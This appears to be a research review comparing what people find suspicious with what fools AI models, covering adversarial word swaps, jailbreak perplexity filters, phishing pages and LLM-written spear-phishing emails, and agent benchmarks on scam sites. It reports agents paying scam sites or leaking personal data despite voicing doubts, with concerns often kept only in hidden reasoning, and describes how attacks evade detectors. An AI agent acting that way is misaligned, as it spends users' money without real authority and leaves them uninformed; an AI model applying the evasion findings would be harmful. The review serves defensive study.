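A dataset that includes failed attempts is a better starting point. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) analysed word swaps that people had written to fool a classifier. It compared whether each attempt succeeded with how strongly the replaced words had influenced the classifier. If readers also rated how suspicious each attempt looked, the same method would give an item-level correlation between suspicion and success.

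Some altered texts may have changed in meaning, in which case the classifier was right to change its answer. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT switched from positive to negative, as many people would.

Attacks that fool language classifiers by replacing words often change the meaning of the text. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowd workers generally disagreed that the new word kept the old one's meaning, for every attack tested and whether or not they saw the context. Asking people whether two long documents are similar tends to hide these changes, because only a few words differ.

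Counting such texts as model failures would also bias any correlation between readers' suspicion and model errors. A smooth substitution that reverses the meaning looks normal to readers and counts as a successful attack, so including it would make unsuspicious texts seem better at fooling models than they are.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, avoided the problem by leaving the original words alone and adding a sentence. According to one passage, Jonathan Powell had suspended a BBC series in 1989. They added that Donald Trump "ends a program on 1988", a sentence most readers would find bizarre, and a question-answering model then named Trump as the person who ended the series.

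### A test for non-suspicion

Morris and colleagues list four constraints that an attacker may need to meet: the text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, shares most of its characters with the original and arouses no suspicion. Meeting the first three doesn't guarantee the last. For example, "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps Shakespeare's meaning and is grammatical, but a reader may well suspect that someone has changed it.

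In one proposed test for non-suspicion, judges see a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and say which ones they think a computer has altered. A text passes if the share of judges who call it altered stays below a chosen limit. That limit depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a child's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

When judges did this for TextFooler's film reviews, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is close to the 69% implied by the later, much larger survey.

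Morris and colleagues then tightened the constraints on the attack. Replacement words and reworded sentences had to be much closer in meaning to the originals, and the changes could not add errors that a grammar checker detected. The judges' accuracy fell to 58.8%, and the attack's success rate on the film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Across five datasets, the success rate dropped by 71 to 88 percentage points.

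So suspicion and attack success fell together, much as they would if someone weakened an image attack. Replacing fewer words probably has a similar effect. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that suspicion rises with the number of replaced words, and *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) found that classifiers of medical papers do worse as more words are replaced with synonyms.

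But the stricter rules mostly excluded rewordings that changed the meaning. When Morris and colleagues dropped only the rule on word similarity, success on the film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Dropping only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. Much of TextFooler's original success therefore depended on loose synonyms, and some of those successes were probably not model errors. The success rate is also the share of original reviews for which the search found any version that worked, so it gives little information about which individual texts fool a model.

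### Text that people cannot read

Small rewordings can fool large language models, which now do many of these classification tasks. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example where a minimal synonym swap flips a model's sentiment classification. These models can also use text that looks like noise to a person.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings that two models would translate back into a given sentence, and found jumbles of words, code fragments and punctuation. Five other models then answered questions about invented facts, so their training data could not supply the answers. They were right 98% of the time with ordinary text and 80% with the jumbled strings. Accuracy was still 54% with a simpler scramble that shuffled the words and added special characters, so keywords alone explain a good part of the result, but not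 all of it.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro compress ten long passages into a mix of abbreviations, symbols, emoji and several languages. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed passages than from the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. The test was small, with three questions per passage, and some students may not have known all the languages.

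None of these texts was an attack, and neither experiment measured suspicion. A reviewer would notice such a string in an email but could not assume that it would have no effect on a model. Conversely, in the attack with planted reasoning, a rewording that people would hardly notice removed most of the effect.

### Perplexity as a stand-in for suspicion

Asking people is slow, so researchers often use perplexity instead. It measures how improbable a text is to a language model:

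perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and P is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. *LBA* (2026) presents a new attack and assesses fluency by perplexity and added grammar errors. It also uses GPT-4o to judge the texts.

Low perplexity does not guarantee that a text reads well. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text that just repeated itself had one of the lowest scores, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) went further and had 81 people judge the fluency of its test prompts. Even these ratings don't measure suspicion, because a perfectly fluent message can still look like a scam.

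Perplexity has been most thoroughly tested on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared five attack methods on ten models, measuring perplexity by how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in real text. The most effective attacks tended to be the most improbable. The strongest, which tries random token changes and keeps those that help, succeeded 89% of the time on average, while one that rewrites requests in fluent language succeeded 13%.

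When Boreiko and colleagues kept the strongest attack below a perplexity limit, it still succeeded 82% of the time. Despite the apparent link between oddness and success, most of its success therefore did not depend on extremely rare token pairs. The limit was lenient, since 99.9% of ordinary text had to pass, and many of the remaining attacks may still have looked strange to a person.

Other attacks are fluent from the start. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, such as role-play scenarios, on six open-weight models. A perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 test records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records reuse prompts across models and filter settings, so the 346 successes represent far fewer distinct attacks. Still, the prompts were at least as probable as harmless ones, and a stricter filter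 would have blocked most harmless prompts too.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found a similar problem with documents planted for a model to retrieve. It reports the chance that a random planted document has higher perplexity than a random clean one, where 0.5 means that perplexity does not help tell them apart. The chance was 0.548 and 0.760 on two sets of general questions, and 0.197 on financial questions, where the planted documents were usually more fluent. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), natural-sounding rewordings fooled two large models 68% to 100% of the time on tasks such as spotting spam and hate speech, and their perplexity was close to that of the unaltered text.

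Few studies look at individual prompts. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) found that a prompt's perplexity is a poor predictor of whether it will fail, except at high values, and that some high-perplexity prompts still succeed. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reworded questions to make models give false answers, and the method with the highest success rate on most models also produced fluent questions. The relation between perplexity and success thus changes direction with the type of attack. Perplexity is also only a rough guide to what people would find suspicious.

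### The same text against different models

How well rewording fools a detector of AI-written text depends heavily on the detector. Some detectors flag text whose words are highly probable, while others learn from labelled examples. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms. This worked well against the first kind, because the synonyms were less probable than the original words, but had almost no effect on the second. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tried a word-by-word search, much like TextFooler's, against a trained detector and found no useful swap in 49 of 50 texts.

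A reader sees the same altered document whichever detector receives it, so a single suspicion score would have to predict both outcomes. The same is true of Pratap and colleagues' jailbreak prompts, which, with no defence in place, succeeded 56% of the time on Granite 4.1, 24% on Phi-4 and never on the other four models.

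## Phishing pages and emails judged by people and by detectors

Phishing has to get past filters and persuade people, so researchers have plenty of evidence on both, though seldom for the same pages or emails. The filters range from small classifiers that count features of a page's code to large language models that process the whole message.

### The cues people use

The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes a method for predicting how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the method for organisations that train their staff with simulated phishing emails. A NIST slide presentation shows click rates in such exercises ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%, but a low rate may only mean that the email was easy to detect.

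The first part of the scale is a count of cues. There are 23 kinds, in five groups:

- errors, such as bad spelling
- technical indicators, such as a link whose text hides the real address
- visual presentation, such as a missing or outdated logo
- language and content, such as urgency or a generic greeting
- common tactics, such as posing as a colleague

The trainer counts every instance of a cue, so three spelling mistakes add three to the total. A total of up to 8 is rated "few", 9 to 14 "some", and 15 or more "many". An email with more cues should be easier to detect.

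The second part is premise alignment, which measures how well the email's story fits the recipient's work. The trainer gives each of five elements an even score from 0 to 8 and calculates:

premise alignment = process + relevance + events + consequences − training

The first four elements are how closely the email mimics a workplace process, how relevant it is to the recipient's job, how well it fits current events, and how worried the recipient would be about not clicking. The last is how fully training or warnings have already covered this kind of email. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

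Suppose an email about an overdue invoice contains six cues. Its alignment score for the finance department might be 6 + 8 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 16, which is medium, and the scale rates the email "very difficult" to detect. For laboratory technicians, the score might be 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 4, which is weak, and the rating drops to "moderately difficult". A filter that reads only the text must give both copies the same score, so it can't reproduce this difference in human suspicion.

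The scale counts imitating a work process as a cue, which is supposed to make an email easier to detect, but the imitation also raises premise alignment, which is supposed to make the email harder to detect.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested the effect of fit more directly. They asked 180 working adults in the US to rate phishing emails that the language model GPT-4o had written for them personally. At the lowest of four levels, the model received only the person's workplace. The higher levels added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. With each level, ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds of a participant choosing "open the link" rose by 28%. From the lowest level to the highest, ratings therefore rose by about 7 points and the odds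 roughly doubled.

The participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing, so these figures don't predict clicks in a real inbox. Their explanations are more informative. They said that details matching their role and routine made an email more credible, while wrong or vague details, or ones unsuited to email, made them suspicious. A recipient can check a coworker's name or a project at a glance, which a filter can't do without access to that information.

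### Phishing pages that evade a detector

Yuan and colleagues studied whether web pages that evade a detector also fool people. They first trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on 80% of a set of 30,000 pages, half of which were phishing pages. On the remaining 20%, it caught 98% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of the legitimate ones.

They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept versions that the detector missed. They added a row of small images to the footer, inserted typos, filled the password box with a readable "123456", or added a background image. They also used 28 real phishing pages that had evaded a security company's commercial detector in 2022.

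Two groups of 235 people each saw screenshots of 15 pages, one for each of 15 well-known brands, and rated them from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate", giving 7,050 judgements. Everyone saw seven legitimate pages. The first group also saw eight unaltered phishing pages, and the second saw four lab-made pages, one of each kind, and four of the real evading pages. The groups recognised legitimate pages about equally often (86% and 88%), so the second group was not just more inclined to call any page phishing.

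| Phishing pages | Called phishing | Odds relative to unaltered pages | Coded answers that named the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | 1 | – |
| Typos | 85% | 5.6 | 69 of 93 |
| Readable password | 50–56% | 1.2 | 11 of 137 |
| Footer images | 50–56% | 1.05 | 8 of 61 |
| New background | 50–56% | 0.93 | 3 of 89 |
| Real evading pages | 63% | 1.6 | – |

The odds come from a logistic regression that accounted for differences between participants and for how well they knew each brand. Only the typo pages and the real evading pages differed significantly from the unaltered ones (p < 0.001 for both). But the regression did not account for differences between individual pages. Each lab-made change appeared on just 15 pages, and the real pages covered only 8 of the 15 brands. The typo effect is large enough to hold despite this limitation, but the smaller effect for the real pages is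 less certain.

Participants' odds of judging a page correctly were about 16% lower for brands whose sites they visited at least sometimes. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence. The regression pools legitimate and phishing pages, so it doesn't show whether the additional mistakes came from accepting phishing pages or rejecting legitimate ones.

Participants also wrote down what had influenced each rating. For pages they thought were phishing, 38% of the 737 coded answers mentioned the text, 23% the layout, 23% what the page asked the user to do, and 9% the images. For pages they thought were legitimate, 46% of the answers described only a general impression, such as the page looking like PayPal's login page.

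People caught about half of the pages with a new background, footer images or a readable password, but rarely because of the change that had fooled the detector. One participant, for example, doubted that Adobe would require a login just to view something. In lens-model terms, the changes were valid cues to the detector's failure, though people hardly used them. Stated reasons can be unreliable, but the detection rates are consistent with them here, since the three changes barely affected how often people caught the page.

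The designs of the two detectors help explain the results. The lab detector uses features of a page's code, such as login forms, hidden buttons and broken links. None of its listed features measures spelling, the cue people noticed most. The commercial detector relied on visual similarity to genuine pages, so exact copies were the easiest for it to catch. The collection that supplied the real phishing pages contained apparent evasion tactics such as blurry logos, cropping and missing company names. These flaws make a page less like the original, but they can also make it look wrong to a person.

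With that type of detector, people's suspicion and a page's chance of evading detection may well rise together. But this probably only partly explains why people did better on the real pages. In their explanations for those pages, 22% of the coded answers correctly cited problems with the text, and only 9% cited the logo.

Overall, people caught 62% of the evading pages and 51% of the unaltered ones. Nearly all of that gap comes from the typo pages and the real pages, because the other three kinds averaged about 53%. If we assume that the lab detector caught all the unaltered pages, phi between a participant's suspicion and the detector's failure is roughly +0.10, or about +0.02 without the typo pages. The first figure means that suspicious-looking pages were slightly more likely to be ones the detector missed. But it only compares types of page, since the study left out altered pages that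 the detector caught.

All these detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary browsing, because participants knew they were looking for phishing. But the screenshots did not show the web address, which some people would have checked. Typos may have stood out more in the second group, because everyone in it judged a series of pages and could become alert to bad spelling.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the changes that matter most to a security team are those that get past both the detector and the user. A typo that hides a page from the detector is less useful to an attacker if it alerts most visitors, a drawback that a new background did not have.

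### Emails that persuade people but alert a model

With emails, some detectors fail in the opposite direction. They catch polished, personal messages that fool people and miss some of the crude ones.

Most employees do not click on any given phishing email, but in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 32.1% of 14,733 employees clicked on at least one simulated phishing email over 15 months. A targeted email is much more likely to be clicked. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the researchers would track their clicks.

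The control group received a lightly edited spam message, and 12% clicked. A second group received emails written by human experts, and 54% clicked. A third group received emails from an automated tool that searched the web for information about each person and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the message, and 54% clicked. A fourth group received emails from the same tool, but people could correct its work, and 56% clicked.

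With about 25 people per group, the control group clearly differs from the others, but the similarity between experts and AI is not well established, since the 95% interval for the fully automated emails' click rate is roughly 35% to 71%. The control email was also generic, so its low click rate reflects the lack of targeting as much as who wrote it.

Visible flaws did not always put people off in the study. A formatting error expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those emails still clicked. That works out at 8 clicks from the 11 faulty emails and 5 from the other 13, though the numbers are too small to show that the error increased clicks.

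Heiding and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both since superseded, rate how suspicious emails were from 0 to 100. The threshold for flagging an email was 50.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, from the click experiment | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
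| Ordinary phishing from databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude detected 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%). All ten it missed were ordinary phishing, which Heiding and colleagues had expected to be the easiest category. GPT-4o's failures were more like the participants', since it flagged most of the ordinary phishing but few of the tailored AI-written messages. How well human suspicion predicts what fools a model could therefore depend on the model.

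Claude made no false alarms on the legitimate emails, but there were only 18 of them, and a detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still make no errors in about one such test in twenty. All 301 AI-written emails came from the same tool and prompt template, so Claude may have picked up on something they shared, such as the kind of sender address. It often gave the sender as its reason for suspicion. Participants cited the sender too, more often than any other suspicious feature, yet more than half of those who received tailored emails clicked.

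People's clicks and models' flags are also not directly comparable, because the participants were going through their mail as usual, while the models had to say how suspicious an email was. In a smaller test with 20 emails, Heiding and colleagues found that models detected more phishing when asked directly about suspicion than when asked what an email was for. Part of the apparent difference between people and models may therefore come from asking the models about suspicion.

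Asking about suspicion can also make a model flag most legitimate emails as well as phishing. In *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral Large missed 5 of 4,904 phishing emails but wrongly flagged 1,337 of 1,962 legitimate ones (68%). Other instructions can make a model miss most phishing. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), email agents missed more than 97% of phishing under prompts chosen to make them fail.

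### Attacks that look safer than real mail

Clicks show that people fall for tailored emails, but don't measure how suspicious the emails look. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected ratings to compare two sets of phishing emails. Five language models wrote one set based on people's public Instagram posts, and the other contained real phishing emails reported to an industry database.

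Seventy participants each rated three phishing emails and two harmless ones for suspicion on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the participants saw the AI-written phishing emails, and the other half saw the collected ones. The harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, a former energy company.

| Group | Phishing emails | Harmless emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written attacks | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
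| Collected phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

The AI-written attacks looked slightly less suspicious than real mail, so anyone sorting that group's emails by how suspicious they looked would have done worse than chance.

The harmless emails may have made the attacks seem more convincing than they would in an inbox. An old work message between strangers can seem odd without its context, and the researchers had removed links and personal identifiers. The participants were also not the attacks' targets, so they could judge whether an email seemed personal but not whether its details were true. Francia and colleagues found that a wrong detail can reveal an attack. The large difference between the two sets of phishing emails is more reliable, because ratings of the harmless emails did not differ significantly between the groups.

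Across the 35 AI-written emails, suspicion was lower when participants found the email more personal (rank correlation −0.49) and the sender more credible (−0.44). The same people gave all the ratings, so a good general impression of an email could have improved every score and strengthened these correlations. Still, the correlations are consistent with the click experiment, in which about 40% of the people who received AI-written emails said the personal content had increased their trust.

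The AI-written emails that participants found most suspicious mainly used threats, romantic interest or an offer of something in return for information. Participants were least suspicious of impersonation and of messages that followed up on the target's posts, such as a recruiter's reply to a post about looking for work.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested safety filters on the prompts used to produce such emails. They did not run a phishing detector on the emails themselves, so their results can only be compared with human judgments indirectly, by type of attack. With default settings, the filter ShieldGemma flagged 29.6% of the prompts for threatening emails and 5.2% of those for follow-up messages, roughly in line with how suspicious people found these types of email. Another filter, WildGuard, flagged prompts for impersonation most often (25.2%), although people found impersonation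 emails among the least suspicious.

### The same emails for people and classifiers

A direct test would give people and a model the same emails and compare their errors on each one. Published studies come close to this but don't quite do it. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 56 studies of phishing text written by language models and lists user susceptibility as the focus of only two. Most of the others examine how to produce or detect such text.

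The click experiment by Heiding and colleagues provides some of the data needed to compare what fools people with what fools models, because both were tested on the same 51 AI-written emails. Claude flagged all of them, so its verdicts cannot be correlated with clicks. GPT-4o flagged about 8 and missed about 43, so its verdicts could be compared with clicks, but Heiding and colleagues do not report that comparison. Each email also went to only one person, so whether that person clicked is a very noisy measure of how convincing the email was.

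Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) provide a better starting point in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*. They created work emails for an invented company with help from ChatGPT 5.2, mostly in pairs of one phishing and one legitimate email on the same subject. The final set has 69 phishing and 77 legitimate emails. Thirty people completed a short training module on phishing cues and then judged every email.

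People caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and correctly accepted 88.8% of the legitimate ones. The researchers had recorded which of six features each email had: a link, an attached file, an impersonal greeting, pressure to act quickly, a sender outside the company, or a request for personal details. Each additional feature raised the odds of catching a phishing email by about 46% but lowered the odds of accepting a legitimate one by about 32%. People treated these features as evidence of phishing even in legitimate emails.

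Phishing emails may also have been harder to spot when they fit with ordinary work. People caught phishing emails about surveys and prizes 88.3% of the time (four emails), but those about building access only 41.7% of the time (two emails). Differences between email subjects were not statistically significant overall.

The researchers also trained two simple kinds of classifier on the same emails, testing each on emails left out of its training:

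| Judge | Information used | Overall accuracy | Phishing caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Whole email | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Logistic regression | Six features | 77.4% | 71.0% |
| Logistic regression | Text and sender | 75.3% | 54.8% |
| Random forest | Six features | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Random forest | Text and sender | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| Random forest | All of these | 96.5% | 95.7% |

With only the six features, both classifiers did a little worse than people. The random forest improved greatly once it had the text, so the text must contain useful patterns that the six features do not capture. Some may be real signs of phishing, such as a lookalike address. Others may be side effects of how the emails were made, since Winokur and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's writing can keep regular stylistic patterns even after people edit it. They also caution that people and classifiers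 may not be using the same information.

They do not compare the errors email by email, but they have released the human judgements for each email, so others could rerun the classifiers and make the comparison. The most accurate classifier would be the least useful for this because it missed only about 3 of the 69 phishing emails, too few for a meaningful correlation with human suspicion. The logistic regression that used the text missed about 31, so it would show much more clearly whether people also trust the emails that fool a classifier. A language model would need a similar mix of successes and failures on the same emails.

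## Scam sites and unreliable web pages met by AI agents

An agent that shops or books travel for someone can recognise a scam and still pay. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested agents on fraudulent websites and recorded what the agents wrote about each site and what they did there.

### Scam sites with a visible red flag

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites in 26 languages, mostly from pages that victims and authorities reported. They ran the sites locally so that no real money or data changed hands. They also built 53 legitimate sites the same way for comparison. Each task starts with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and requires one final action, such as making a payment or entering a password.

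Many real scam sites reveal the fraud only after payment, when the goods never arrive. An agent can't detect what a page doesn't show, so Wu and colleagues made sure every site displayed a key red flag before the final action. One rental site, for example, asked for a $150 deposit to a private owner and stated that it would not count towards the rental. About half of the original sites already contained at least part of their red flag, and the researchers added one to the rest.

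Six models each attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites, once per task. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final action, even if it also warned the user. In a separate experiment, the agents had to look around the same sites and say whether each was legitimate or a scam.

| Model | Deceived during the task | Stopped and warned | Recognised scam when asked | False alarms when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
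| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% |

The agents completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so they did not avoid scams by refusing to act on every site. GPT-5.6 Luna's 11% makes it look slightly better at avoiding scams than it is. In another 10% of its attempts, it neither took the final action nor warned anyone, mostly because of its own limitations as an agent. It also issued warnings no more often than Claude Haiku 5.5.

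When asked directly, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them. They rarely mistook legitimate sites for scams, although some fake trust signals appeared only on the scam sites, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. The models that recognised the most scams were not the ones that resisted them best. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% and fell for 35%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest and fell for only 18%.

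### Naming a risk and paying anyway

Agents may look more closely when asked about fraud than they do while shopping, so these figures don't prove that they had recognised the scams when they fell for them. The original attempts are better evidence of a gap between recognising a scam and acting on that recognition. In 220 of the 492 attempts where the agent was deceived (45%), it named a risk specific to the site before taking the final action. One agent noted that a site wanted 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles, then paid the money. In the other 55%, agents named no such risk even though the red flag had been on their screen, so failing to recognise a scam may matter about as much as recognising it and failing to act.

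Agents usually justified going ahead by citing the user's request. Wu and colleagues found that agents expressed some concern in 354 deceived attempts, apparently a broader count than the 220, and cited the user's request in 317 of them. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees or payments to private individuals. Yet in 1,230 of the 1,700 attempts that ended in a warning, the agent stated that the request did not authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions, so an agent's stated reason, like a person's, may not be its real one.

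Agents went ahead on 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but on only 2% of those that asked for login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Even after raising a concern, they proceeded in 328 of 1,433 attempts involving payments, compared with 3 of 360 involving sensitive data. It seems more likely that agents treat handing over a password as forbidden and paying an odd fee as part of the task than that they simply ignore their own doubts, which should produce closer rates.

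The effect of a warning supports this reading. Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with three of the models and added one sentence to the user's request: "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details". Deception fell by 24 percentage points overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. Completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3 points. Of the 132 deceived attempts in which the agent had already named a risk, 130 now ended in a warning. Of the 155 in which it had named none, 146 did, which means the sentence also helped agents notice risks or take them seriously enough to mention. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible reduced deception by only 1 point.

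In 164 (75%) of the 220 deceived attempts where the agent's reasoning could be compared with the short messages it wrote alongside its actions, the concern appeared only in the reasoning, so someone who read just the messages would have missed it.

### Which sites deceived the agents

Of the 363 scam sites, 186 deceived none of the models and 13 deceived all six. The odds of deception were about ten times higher when the task involved a request for money, and 2.4 times higher when the site had a plausible web address under its own brand. The sites that were hardest to detect looked like ordinary shops or services asking for an ordinary payment.

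People would probably find such sites less suspicious too, in which case human suspicion and model failure would be negatively correlated. But Wu and colleagues collected no human judgements of the sites. They drew their catalogue of frauds partly from consumer advisories, so people would presumably name many of the same warning signs. Their data includes sites that failed as well as sites that succeeded, so researchers could test the correlation directly by asking people to rate all 363 for suspicion and comparing the ratings with the number of models each site deceived. That number is a noisy measure, however, because each model attempted each site only once. Telling agents that payments were real left the overall rate of deception almost unchanged, but 77 deceived attempts became warnings and 61 warnings became deceived attempts.

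One result hints that people and agents may respond to the same cue in opposite ways. Scammers add invented reviews, borrowed security seals and fake team pages to reassure visitors. When Wu and colleagues removed these, deception rose by 5 points, so the additions may have been making agents suspicious, although the difference was not statistically conclusive. The result fits what agents wrote when asked about a site. They pointed to a fake trust signal on nearly all the scam sites but named the actual fraud on only a third to a half of them. Nearly half of the attempts that ended in a warning (817 of 1,700) stopped before the agent had seen the decisive evidence. These agents were reacting to a general impression, much like the people who judged phishing pages by how they looked.

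The placement of the red flags limits what the benchmark can show about the open web. An agent can't recognise a risk on a real site that gives no sign of fraud, so the share of losses that follow a recognised risk is probably lower than 45% there. Some agents also suspected they were being tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated about this in 70% of its attempts. Excluding all such attempts changed each model's deception and detection rates by up to 8 points. This supports the general pattern, but 8 points is large compared with the differences between some models.

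### Agents that voice suspicion and hand over personal data

*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes Scammer4U, a benchmark of 91 scam sites that the researchers built. They sent agents to these sites with a user's name, address, payment card, password and US social security number. They tested four models, older than most of those in ScamWorld: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Over about 7,500 sessions, an independent language model judged whether the agent had flagged the site as suspicious in its reasoning.

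In one condition of Roy and colleagues' study, agents had to stop before each submission and ask themselves whether the site was safe. They submitted critical data in 35.9% of the sessions in which they voiced suspicion and 66.1% of those in which they voiced none. The overall rate was 49.4%, which implies that agents voiced suspicion in just over half of the sessions and that the correlation (phi) between suspicion and submission was about −0.30. An agent's suspicion is therefore only a moderate predictor of whether it will give the data away.

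Some of that 35.9% may reflect recognition that came too late. In the example that gave the paper its title, Llama 4 Scout expressed suspicion after it had submitted a social security number and card details. ScamWorld's count avoids this problem by including only risks that agents named before the final action.

Instructions to be careful helped less than in ScamWorld. With no guidance, agents leaked critical data in 72.7% of sessions. A one-line privacy reminder reduced this to 62.4%, a phishing checklist to 51.9% and a pause for reflection to 49.4%. The checklist cut Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 54.5% to 19.1%, but Llama 4 Scout's only from 82.3% to 81.4%.

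These agents gave away the same kind of data that ScamWorld's agents almost always protected. Newer models may have learned to guard it, but the difference could also come from the benchmarks' different sites and tasks. Roy and colleagues point out that their agents leaked nothing on ten harmless sites that asked for the same information. However, they define a leak as critical data reaching an attacker's server. If the harmless sites had no such server, no leak could have been recorded there, and the result would not show that the agents could tell the two kinds of site apart.

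Most of the scam sites came in pairs that differed in only one feature. Adding urgency, such as a countdown timer, changed leakage by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. People treat urgency as a sign of phishing, so it may affect their suspicion without affecting these models. Leakage did not differ significantly between obvious and subtle versions of a scam either. Subtle scams seemed more dangerous in the unpaired data only because the researchers had more often written them for types of site where agents leaked more anyway.

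"Obvious" and "subtle" were also the researchers' own labels. Sixteen human reviewers tried to tell some of the sites from captures of real phishing pages, and they were right 47.5% of the time. That suggests the sites were realistic, but it doesn't measure how suspicious they looked.

In a smaller test, the security company Varonis found that an email agent blocked a malicious app and a phishing link in a gift card email, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*. But the agent sent customer data to an attacker who posed as a colleague working remotely. Nothing visible in such a request reveals the attacker, so the agent would have had to check who was asking.

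### When nothing on the page looks wrong

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tested whether 19 models would include plausible falsehoods in summaries for users. In each of 60 scenarios, a search had returned a false or misleading document. The models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of these documents, and they included fake charities 99.5% of the time. On ScamWorld's eight charity sites, where a red flag was visible, the deception rate ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the model. Different models and tasks account for some of that gap, but a model also has very little evidence of fraud when an appeal for money contains no visible contradiction.

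When Schlichtkrull added a critical background note about the source, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 61.7% to 1.7%, and every other model's rate also fell. The scenarios included no genuine documents, so the test doesn't measure how many of those the models would also have rejected. Schlichtkrull wrote the scenarios with Claude Opus 4 and edited them until they seemed plausible to him, but he didn't collect ratings from anyone else.

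### Relevance, references and tone

Without such a note, a model has to judge credibility from the text and its source. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) lists five factors that ought to matter: who the source is, how reliable it has been, how good the current evidence is, whether the pieces of evidence are independent, and when the events happened. Experiments since 2024 suggest that models respond to some of these, but also to features that an attacker can easily add.

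Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web passage arguing yes and another arguing no. They measured each passage's win rate, which is how often the model gave that passage's answer, and how it changed when they edited the passage. As a control, they added the words "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or slightly lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line that said the passage was about the question raised it substantially.

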